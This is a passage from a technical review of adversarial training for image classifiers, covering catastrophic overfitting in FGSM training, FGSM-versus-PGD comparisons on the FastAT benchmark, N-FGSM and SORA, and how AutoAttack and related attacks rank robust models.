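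The evidence from unmodified images is more limited. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%, but made no difference at 16/255.

A rival explanation is that the network learns to identify the class from the perturbation itself. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants in training data to control a model's answers. They penalised perturbation patterns shared by images of the same class, which prevented the collapse at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their direct measurements fit the explanation less well, because perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, and class-specific patterns should keep them apart. Zhao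 and colleagues attribute the overlap to the patterns being weak.

They also fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch and then resumed FGSM training. This usually restored stable training for a time, but the networks tended to collapse again.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point to gradients that become concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, however small its gradient entry. The cosine between the gradient g and the FGSM step is

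$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

The cosine is 1 if all d entries of the gradient have the same size. If only 30 of the 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image are non-zero, and those are equal in size, it is about 0.1. In the experiments, the cosine fell sharply when training collapsed. The proposed remedy uses a norm between L2 and L∞ and moves it towards L2 when the gradient becomes concentrated in a few entries. This prevented the collapse, but it also shortens the perturbation, which could account for some of the benefit. The concentration may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause, since the two appear at the same time.

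These accounts agree on how training ends up. The gradient at the clean image no longer describes the loss a full step away, FGSM examples stop being harmful, and the network trains much as it would on clean images. The accounts disagree about what starts the process. The batch-by-batch measurements suggest that the gradients lose their alignment first, then PGD accuracy falls, and the unusual weakness to short steps develops last. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues have the best evidence about the cause, because they made a stable setup collapse by changing the data. It remains uncertain whether natural features have the same effect as the patterns they added. The nearly flat loss that Pan describes could explain why training does not then undo the collapse.

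### How the risk depends on the budget, the norm and the number of steps

The risk of a collapse grows with the budget. These are the largest L∞ budgets at which two groups trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 without a collapse:

| Training attack | Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 30 epochs | Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6/255 | 5/255 |
| FGSM with a random start | 9/255 | 8/255 |
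| FGSM with a random start, no clipping to the box | – | 11/255 |

The groups used different learning-rate schedules and different step sizes after a random start (1.25ε and ε). Longer training may also increase the risk of collapse. Kim and colleagues used random starts with a step of 1.25ε, and their 200-epoch runs collapsed at 8/255, although the 30-epoch runs had not.

A collapse can distort a comparison of clean accuracy across budgets. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, FGSM training gave higher clean accuracy than PGD training (85.6% against 80.9%), but its robust accuracy was 0.0%, against 50.6% for PGD.

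On ImageNet, the threshold for collapse seems to be near 6/255, but results conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. Mehouachi and Jabari reproduce results from de Jorge and colleagues (2022) that show the reverse, where plain FGSM training reached 0.08% robust accuracy and training with random starts reached 16.5%. Those runs started from pretrained weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with several random seeds, so chance may explain part of the conflict.

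Single-step training can also collapse under L2 if the budget is large enough. It is often described as resistant partly because the budgets being compared are unequal. Mehouachi and Jabari compared L∞ training at 8/255, which collapsed, with L2 training at 32/255, which did not. But an L2 budget of 32/255 is 0.125, about a fourteenth of the L2 length of a full L∞ perturbation of 8/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report a collapse on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of about 2, but not at 1.5. FGSM perturbations of 6/255 to 8/255 have L2 lengths of 1.3 to 1.7, so training seems to become unstable at broadly similar L2 lengths under both norms. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is well below that range.

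A second gradient step lowers the risk of collapse but does not remove it. Two-step PGD training with steps of ε/2 was stable at 8/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs and in Kim and colleagues' 200-epoch runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it collapsed at larger budgets, as did "free" training, which uses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights. Ten-step PGD training did not collapse at any budget they tried, up to 16/255. Step length may explain the difference. At 16/255, two-step PGD takes steps of 8/255, which are already long enough for plain FGSM training to collapse, while ten-step PGD takes steps of only 3.2/255.

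## Comparing single-step and PGD training under one recipe

Published FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks usually differ in more than the training attack. When the rest of the recipe is the same and the single-step method doesn't collapse, PGD training on CIFAR-10 gives two to three points higher accuracy under AutoAttack and takes about 3.5 to 5.5 times as much computation.

### The FastAT benchmark

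Pan and Yao designed FastAT to remove the other differences. On CIFAR-10, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs in batches of 128, using stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The learning rate follows a one-cycle schedule, which raises it and then lowers it. The training images are randomly cropped after four pixels of padding and randomly flipped, and label smoothing is 0.4. FastAT allows no extra data and chooses each saved version by its PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. These are some of the results, averaged over three seeds:

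| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM adds a lot of random noise before its single step. GAT and NuAT, which are also single-step methods, penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

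How single-step training compares with PGD depends on whether the PGD baseline uses weight averaging. Compared with plain PGD, N-FGSM has 3.4 points higher AutoAttack accuracy at 28% of the training time, but its clean accuracy is 6.8 points lower. Compared with PGD with weight averaging, N-FGSM is 2.7 points lower under AutoAttack and 3.8 points lower on clean images. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of averaged PGD under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but in the CIFAR-10 results, single-step methods surpass PGD under AutoAttack only when PGD is trained without weight averaging.

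The single-step methods should probably be compared with averaged PGD rather than plain PGD, because plain PGD seems to be the only one of these methods trained without weight averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but that can't be true if they list PGD both with and without it. Averaging needs a second copy of the weights, which would explain why peak memory was 1.30 GB for plain PGD but 1.39 GB for averaged PGD, FGSM and N-FGSM. The same gap appears on the other two datasets. Pan's later analysis of the benchmark's collapsed single-step runs also refers to their averaged weights. Anyone who reruns the benchmark can check for the averaging setting in both the shared settings file and the separate file for each method.

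A complete test would train models with FGSM and with PGD, each with and without averaging. FastAT has no single-step result without averaging, so it can't show whether averaging helps PGD more than it helps single-step training.

The paper also omits the training budget and the number of PGD steps. The accuracies are consistent with the usual budget of 8/255. PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, which is consistent with about six steps if every gradient took the same time, or slightly more after allowing for costs that both methods share.

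### Why plain FGSM has such low clean accuracy

In the FastAT results, FGSM training gives 13 points lower clean accuracy than averaged PGD training. This is surprising because a weaker training attack normally leaves clean accuracy higher. The rule for choosing which version of the model to save probably explains the gap.

If training collapses, the rule keeps a version from before the collapse, when the learning rate is still high and the network is undertrained. The FGSM networks in FastAT appear to come from this early stage, since their 69.2% clean accuracy and 43.0% accuracy under PGD-10 are close to the 73% and 44% that Pan measured just before a collapse around epoch 20.

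Teymourian and colleagues trained the same architecture with FGSM at 8/255 and got 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. These figures are consistent with a network tested after its robustness collapsed. The two groups' clean accuracies for FGSM training are 16 points apart, but neither shows how successful single-step training affects clean accuracy, because the other group's network had barely trained and Teymourian and colleagues' network wasn't robust.

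Reporting the epoch of each chosen version would make the problem visible. It would also help to show PGD training at the same epoch, or to compare the two attacks at a budget small enough for FGSM to stay stable, such as 4/255.

Selecting checkpoints by robust accuracy can also make clean accuracy vary more between runs. For N-FGSM, the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 points for clean accuracy but only 0.4 for AutoAttack accuracy, perhaps because the selected checkpoints came from different epochs in different runs. With 1,000 held-out images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so checkpoints from quite different epochs can look equally good.

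### Other settings that can change the result

**Robust overfitting.** In long PGD training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then gradually falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found this on several datasets and under both L∞ and L2. They also found that stopping plain PGD training early matched the gains of nearly all recent improvements to it. Yan and colleagues' wide L∞-trained network lost about seven points of robust accuracy between its best and last versions. Stopping one method early and training the other to the end can therefore create a large difference unrelated to the training attack.

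Weight averaging helps even with early stopping. Plain PGD training in FastAT already used the checkpoint that did best on held-out data, yet averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. The learning rate schedule may be one reason. The weights are noisy while the learning rate is high, and robust overfitting may have begun by the time it has fallen. Averaging reduces the noise before the learning rate falls.

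*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. That is over twice the gap between N-FGSM and averaged PGD.

**Batch normalisation** rescales a network's internal features. In training mode, it uses the current batch's statistics and updates the running averages used at test time. In evaluation mode, it uses those running averages without updating them. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that computing the training attack in evaluation mode slightly raised clean accuracy and left robustness about the same. Evaluation mode also makes the comparison cleaner, because in training mode a ten-step attack adds ten partly altered versions of each batch to the running averages, whereas FGSM adds only one.

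**Schedule length.** Teymourian and colleagues used a much shorter recipe, with 30 epochs, a higher peak learning rate of 0.2, and no mention of label smoothing or weight averaging. These are the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 under both recipes:

| Training | 100 epochs (FastAT): clean | AutoAttack | 30 epochs: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 14.2% |
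| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 78.9% | 44.0% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 84.3% | 18.6% |
| PGD, no averaging | 85.4% | 44.3% | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| PGD, averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | – | – |

Without averaging, PGD training for 30 epochs gives 2.1 points higher AutoAttack accuracy and 6.2 points lower clean accuracy than PGD training for 100 epochs. Robust overfitting could explain this pattern, but the two recipes also differ in other ways.

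The gap between N-FGSM and PGD varies much less across recipes than their accuracies do. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scores 3.8 points higher with FastAT's recipe than with the shorter recipe, and PGD with averaging scores 4.0 points higher than PGD with the shorter recipe. PGD leads N-FGSM by 2.7 points when both use averaging and by 2.5 when neither does. This is good evidence that PGD's extra steps improve robustness, but by less than a good recipe does.

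NuAT's high ranking does not carry over from one recipe to another. It is the best single-step method under AutoAttack in FastAT's CIFAR-10 results, but with the shorter recipe it averages 18.6%, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. The same group got a stable 45.9% from it on PreActResNet-18, a slightly different 18-layer network.

An average over seeds can also hide a collapse. With the shorter recipe, FGSM with a random start averages 14.2% with a standard deviation of 20.0 points. Three runs at 42.5%, 0% and 0% would give these figures, and none of those runs is near the average, so it is better to report every run.

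### Shared settings and tuning effort

Training with a shared recipe shows only which attack does better with those settings, which may suit one method more than another. Tuning each method separately is closer to what a user would do, but the comparison is fair only if every method gets a similar number of tuning trials.

Teymourian and colleagues proposed a single-step method, SORA, and kept its settings fixed across datasets and architectures after tuning it on a few of them. For the other methods, they started from the original authors' recommended settings and adjusted them where necessary. They report spending at least as much time on many of these methods as on their own. They argue that a fast method is no longer fast if it needs extensive tuning.

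For each batch, N-FGSM needs two forward and two backward passes, one of each for the attack and one of each for the weight update. Ten-step PGD needs eleven of each. Trying six N-FGSM settings therefore takes slightly more computation than one PGD-10 run. If PGD works well at its default settings, tuning N-FGSM this way removes most of its saving.

Tuning can also move a method to a different balance of clean and robust accuracy without making it better. When Teymourian and colleagues halved N-FGSM's step size on CIFAR-10 and kept the nominal budget at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.1% to 86.6% and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 48.7% to 39.8%.

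### How N-FGSM works

De Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM in 2022 to prevent the collapse of single-step training. It first adds random noise η to the image, with each value drawn uniformly from −2ε to 2ε. It then computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes a full FGSM step from there:

$$\delta = \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{uniform}(-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon)$$

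The method clips the altered image to the range from 0 to 1 but does not clip δ back to ±ε. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value can therefore change by up to 24/255. Suppose a pixel has value 0.500, the noise adds 0.040, and the gradient there is positive. The step then adds 0.031, and the network trains on 0.571. FGSM with a random start would have clipped this to 0.531.

N-FGSM perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's in the L2 norm, since the average squared change per value is (4/3 + 1)ε². Much of that length comes from noise, which does little to raise the loss. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the method's stability to the variety of perturbation sizes, which makes it harder for the network to become robust at only one distance.

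### What "8/255" means for different training attacks

Because N-FGSM leaves the box and other attacks often stop short of its edge, methods with the same nominal budget can train on attacks of quite different strength. A simple way to compare them is to ask how far, on average, each attack moves an image value in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\text{average push} = \text{mean of } \delta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

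For FGSM, the average push is ε. For N-FGSM it is also ε, because the noise averages out. FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255 starts each value somewhere between −8/255 and 8/255. In the direction of the step, 62.5% of values reach the limit, and the rest end up between 2/255 and 8/255, with an average of 5/255. The average push is therefore

$$0.625 \times 8 + 0.375 \times 5 = 6.9 \quad \text{(in units of } 1/255\text{)}$$

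or 0.86ε. Two-step PGD with steps of 4/255 moves a value by at most 8/255 from its random start. Half of the values reach the limit and the other half average 4/255, for a push of at most 6/255, or 0.75ε.

SORA also starts from random noise within ±ε. It then draws a separate step for each image value, uniformly between 0 and a maximum α*. The maximum depends on how linear the loss has recently been:

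$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right), \qquad v = \text{running average of } \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Here g is the gradient used to make the attack and g′ is the gradient at the attacked image. If the two are the same, v is 1 and the maximum step size is at its cap of 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the maximum falls below the cap only when v is below about 0.68. This almost never happened on CIFAR-10 after the first few batches, so SORA behaved like FGSM with random step sizes averaging ε.

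The table compares these pushes with Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at a nominal 8/255. The pushes don't account for clipping to valid pixel values, and those for PGD are upper limits.

| Training attack | Average push | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, half step | 0.50ε | 86.6% | 39.8% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 0.75ε | 83.8% | 46.9% |
| SORA, cap of 1.5ε | 0.75ε | 84.0% | 45.7% |
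| FGSM with a random start | 0.86ε | 82.6% | 47.2% |
| SORA, cap of 2ε | 1.00ε | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| N-FGSM | 1.00ε | 79.1% | 48.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.00ε | 79.4% | 50.6% |
| SORA, cap of 2.5ε | 1.25ε | 75.9% | 49.4% |

Clean accuracy closely follows the average push across methods. Attacks with the same push give clean accuracies within a point of one another, while raising SORA's cap from 1.5ε to 2.5ε lowers clean accuracy by 8.1 points. Most of the difference in clean accuracy between these methods therefore seems to come from the effective budget rather than the number of steps. With only eight rows, the pattern could be partly luck, but changing the nominal budget gives a consistent result. N-FGSM has 87.4% clean accuracy at 4/255, close to its 86.6% with half a step at 8/255.

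Multi-step training has a real advantage in the last column. At a push of about ε, PGD-10 training gives the same clean accuracy as N-FGSM and SORA but is about two points more accurate under the PGD-10 attack. Under AutoAttack, it leads N-FGSM by 2.2 points on this network.

### N-FGSM and SORA from 4/255 to 16/255

Teymourian and colleagues also trained networks with single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. They don't give the test budget, but the accuracies make sense only if they tested each network at its own training budget. A network trained at 4/255 would score far below the reported 66% if tested at 8/255.

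| Budget | N-FGSM: clean | PGD-10 | SORA: clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.1% | 48.7% | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% | 29.2% | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Neither method collapses at any of these budgets, although plain FGSM training usually does at 8/255. The two are nearly equal up to 8/255. At 12/255, SORA's clean accuracy is 2.8 points higher and its robustness is about the same. At 16/255, its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher, but its robustness is 2.1 points lower. SORA may have shortened its steps at these budgets, which would make its average perturbation smaller.

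Two other single-step methods worked at 8/255 but failed at 16/255. ATAS, the method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sets each image's step size based on the size of its past gradients. Its clean accuracy fell only from 87.3% at 8/255 to 83.9% at 16/255, but its PGD-10 accuracy fell from 41.9% to 8.9%. MultiGrad changes only the image values whose gradients have the same sign across several random starts. It still worked at 12/255, with 36.7% PGD-10 accuracy, but dropped to 0.0% at 16/255.

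The sweep doesn't include PGD training, so it can't show whether the two-point advantage of multi-step training grows with the budget. The advantage probably does grow, because the loss is less linear over longer distances.

### What more PGD steps cost and buy

Teymourian and colleagues compared PGD training with two and ten steps, using the shorter recipe at 8/255. The table adds N-FGSM and counts each forward and backward pass as one pair:

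| Training | Pairs of passes per batch | ResNet-18: clean | AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 82.5% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 83.8% | 42.2% | 87.3% | 42.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 79.2% | 46.5% | 83.3% | 47.2% |

Going from two steps to ten raises AutoAttack accuracy by 4.2 points on ResNet-18 and lowers clean accuracy by 4.6. The step size also changed, so the number of steps does not account for all of this difference. Ten steps of 2/255 can move every pixel value from one side of the perturbation box to the other, but two steps of 4/255 cannot. Part of the effect is therefore the same as that of a larger budget. A better test would give both attacks the same average perturbation size, for example by using two steps of 8/255, though steps that long are more likely to cause collapse.

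Extra attack steps matter less when the perturbation budget is small. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on the network's response in a few sensitive directions, computed from its weights and active units. On MNIST, the penalty takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 40-step PGD training when the perturbation's L2 length was at most 1.2% of the image's, and three-step training up to 2%. Beyond those limits, PGD training did better. A typical MNIST image has an L2 length of about 9, so the limits are roughly 0.11 and 0.19, far below the L2 budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh used. The method relies on the network being nearly linear around each image, and one gradient step is also enough under that condition.

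FastAT trains every method for 100 epochs, so averaged PGD takes 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM. Matching their training times would mean cutting PGD to about 28 epochs or extending N-FGSM to about 360. Extending N-FGSM would probably not help it much, because long training brings robust overfitting and a higher risk of collapse. Cutting PGD might reduce its robustness only slightly, since the shorter recipe reached 46.5% under AutoAttack in 30 epochs without averaging. Equal epochs may therefore favor PGD less than the difference in training time suggests. Pan and Yao did not test either change.

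Free training, which uses each gradient twice, allows a comparison at partly matched computation. Teymourian and colleagues ran it for 10 epochs with eight updates per batch, or 80 forward-backward passes for each batch of the dataset, compared with 60 for N-FGSM and 330 for PGD-10 over 30 epochs. On ResNet-18, free training reached 42.1% AutoAttack accuracy, N-FGSM 44.0% and PGD-10 46.5%. In these results, PGD-10 used 5.5 times as much computation as N-FGSM and gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy. Whether that gain justifies the extra computation depends on how often the network has to be retrained.

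### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

FGSM comes closer to PGD when training starts from a robust network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned Swin and ViT transformers that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They used five smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and photographs of dog breeds, and trained with either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD with steps of ε/4. In different runs, they updated all the weights, only the final classification layer (linear probing), mainly the bias terms, or small added layers called adapters.

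On Swin, averaged over the datasets and the four kinds of fine-tuning, models trained with FGSM were less accurate under a PGD-10 attack than models trained with PGD, by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was higher by 0.35 and 1.21 points, respectively. FGSM training took a quarter of the time, as expected from two forward-backward passes instead of eight. On ViT at 8/255, FGSM training gave 1.85 points lower robust accuracy and 1.27 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training. One would expect these differences if FGSM is a slightly weaker training attack and training has not collapsed.

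Results varied around these averages. At 8/255, full fine-tuning of Swin with FGSM lost 0.1 points of robust accuracy on Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Bagchi recorded each run's best test accuracy under PGD-10, so their results would not show a later decline. They ran AutoAttack on only two datasets, with 1,000 test images each, and the average gap there was 0.1 to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few images.

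Larger budgets bring the problems back. The table shows how many points of PGD-10 accuracy FGSM lost to PGD on Caltech256 with Swin:

| Budget | All weights | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 12/255 | 3.2 | – |
| 16/255 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| 24/255 | both failed | 5.9 |
| 32/255 | – | 5.9 |

FGSM training began to overfit at 12/255 and collapsed at 16/255 when all weights could change, but it never collapsed, even at 32/255, when only the final layer could change. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that fixing most of the weights prevents the feature distortion that a collapse requires. The remaining gap between FGSM and PGD training at large budgets then comes from FGSM being the weaker attack. They found that FGSM and PGD perturbations point in increasingly different directions as the budget grows.

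Training did not collapse here, so the usual remedies for collapse did not help. On Caltech256 at 8/255, averaged over the four kinds of fine-tuning, FGSM reached 53.7% robust accuracy both with and without the gradient-alignment penalty, but the penalty made training take 51% longer. FGSM with a random start reached 53.3%.

The choice of weights to train affected accuracy much more than the choice of attack. On the dog photographs at 8/255, PGD fine-tuning of all Swin's weights gave 65.3% clean and 24.5% robust accuracy, while training mainly the bias terms gave 86.2% and 37.2%. FGSM gave 66.8% and 23.8% when all the weights were trained, and 86.5% and 35.9% when mainly the bias terms were. Someone with a robust pretrained network and a budget of 8/255 or less would do better to use the time FGSM saves to compare ways to fine-tune than to run more attack steps.

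## Measuring robustness so that the models can be ranked

Ranking the models requires testing them all with the same strong attacks. A weak attack misses adversarial examples more often on some models than on others, depending on the training method, so it can rank them in the wrong order.

### How weak tests misrank models

Pan and Yao tested every network in the FastAT benchmark with both PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 averages over three seeds. SSAT, a single-step method by Kim and colleagues, tries several points along the FGSM step. LIET, also a single-step method, removes label information during training.

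| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |
| PGD | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |
| FGSM | 42.99% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.2 |

SSAT is 5.2 points ahead of plain PGD training under PGD-50 but 6.0 points behind it under AutoAttack. SSAT also trails N-FGSM by 1.6 points under PGD-50 and by 9.4 under AutoAttack. The order of LIET and averaged PGD training also reverses between the two attacks.

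The two kinds of PGD training have the smallest drops of all the methods in the benchmark. A test that uses only PGD therefore overstates the robustness of single-step training relative to PGD training, which matters when deciding whether one can replace the other. Adding steps to the attack doesn't solve the problem, since going from 10 steps to 50 lowers SSAT's accuracy by only 0.9 points, less than it lowers the accuracy of plain PGD training.

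### Gradient masking and its signs

The bent loss that develops in FGSM training is one form of gradient masking, because it gives the attack misleading gradients. Another form comes from large differences between the network's class scores. With two classes and a score margin of m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten does not change any prediction, but it can raise a margin from 1 to 10 and shrink this factor from 0.27 to 0.00005. PGD under L∞ uses only the gradient's sign, so small gradients alone do not weaken it, but rounding errors corrupt very small gradients and can turn them into zeros if they are small enough.

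The clearest sign of masking is higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images, as in the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

Accuracy that keeps falling as the attack gets more steps is another sign. Pan's collapsed FGSM-trained network (November 2026) scored 86% under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, which could move a pixel value at most 6/255 from its starting point, although the budget was 8/255. Ten-step PGD broke the same network. In another of Pan's experiments, a collapsed network scored 74.0% under FGSM, 43.2% under PGD-10 on held-out images, and 7.5% under AutoAttack.

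Even a 50-step attack may not show how badly a network has collapsed. When Pan trained networks with his single-step method without its reset to averaged weights, the ones that didn't collapse scored about 55% under PGD-50 and 51% under AutoAttack. The two that collapsed had 92% to 93% clean accuracy and scored about 25% under PGD-50, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. High clean accuracy with apparently decent robustness should therefore prompt more tests.

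One of these collapsed networks also had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, so the usual rule for choosing a saved version would have favoured it. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the held-out distribution. But he compares accuracy under 10 attack steps on held-out images with accuracy under 50 steps on test images, so the weaker attack may account for part of the difference.

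A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs, so it should not beat a white-box attack, which can also use the weights and gradients. If the black-box attack finds many adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Talluri's AUTO-ART tool automatically checks the gap between the two attacks, with a threshold of 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points, the threshold is loose, because a much smaller gap can reverse a ranking.

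Another useful check is to raise the test budget until accuracy should reach zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, something is wrong with the test, though the plateau by itself doesn't show whether the network or the attack is the cause. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at L2 budgets of up to 3.0. Accuracy under PGD fell to 0.01%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack stopped falling at about 5.3%. Here the Carlini–Wagner attack was at fault, since PGD broke nearly all the images it had failed to break.

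### Why a higher loss does not always mean an error

PGD can also fail on a network with informative gradients, because it maximises cross-entropy loss, and a higher loss does not always produce an error. With two classes, the loss alone determines whether the classifier is wrong. With ten, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct answer and a loss above ln 10 (2.30) guarantees an error, but between those values the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes.

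Liu and colleagues give an example with two altered versions of one image:

| Version | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | right |
| Lower loss | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | wrong |

An attack that maximises the loss can select a version of an image that doesn't fool the network over one that does. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes. On a ResNet-18, it succeeded on 190 test images where PGD failed, even though PGD reached a higher average loss on those images.

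Their own attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers the probabilities of the weaker classes in stages so that the strongest wrong class gains. The next table gives their results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, converted to robust accuracy at 8/255. MART, HAT and LOAT are modified versions of adversarial training, and APGD is PGD with an adaptive step size.

| Training | PGD, 500 steps | APGD | Carlini–Wagner | SDM |
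|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 43.5% | 42.7% | 43.7% | 41.2% |
| MART | 51.5% | 50.6% | 46.3% | 45.6% |
| HAT | 53.1% | 52.3% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| LOAT | 54.9% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

PGD overstates the robustness of the network trained with plain PGD training by at least 2.2 points and that of the other three by about six. MART's lead over plain PGD training shrinks from 8.1 points when measured with PGD to 4.4 with SDM. All four networks were trained on PGD examples with the same budget, so changing only the training loss can make PGD a much weaker test.

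The best single attack also depends on the norm. Against the MART network, the Carlini–Wagner attack is 5.2 points stronger than PGD under L∞ but 11.8 points weaker under L2 at a budget of 1.0. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, APGD is slightly stronger than SDM at 16/255 and above, although they write that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget. These differences are a good reason to combine attacks and count an image as robust only if no attack succeeds on it.

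### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as such a combination, with fixed settings so that nobody has to tune it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that it has faced more than 50 models and serves as the standard test on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

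| Part | How it searches | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss, halves the step size when progress stalls, and returns to the best point so far | Badly chosen step sizes |
| APGD-T | Runs the same search towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes, with a loss based on score differences | Images on which cross-entropy misleads the attack, and gradients that large scores have shrunk |
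| FAB-T | Looks for the nearest decision boundary with each of those classes | Adversarial examples that lie close to the image |
| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's scores | Misleading or missing gradients |

APGD-T's loss for a target class t is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third largest and fourth largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack simply by producing larger scores.

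*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) shows a shortened run on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly before any attack, and an ordinary PGD attack left 29 correctly classified. APGD-CE left 27, and an untargeted form of APGD with the score-based loss broke one more, for a robust accuracy of 52%. The same network's robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 59.5%. The short run demonstrates the method, but with only 50 images the standard error is about seven points, which is too large to rank models.

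On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two APGD attacks cause nearly all of the drop in accuracy. In Pan's tests, FAB-T and Square together lowered accuracy by at most another 0.02 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB for this reason and uses a fixed quarter of the test images, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. This difference is harmless if every network is given the same shortened test, but it is large enough to make a network falsely appear to beat a published figure.

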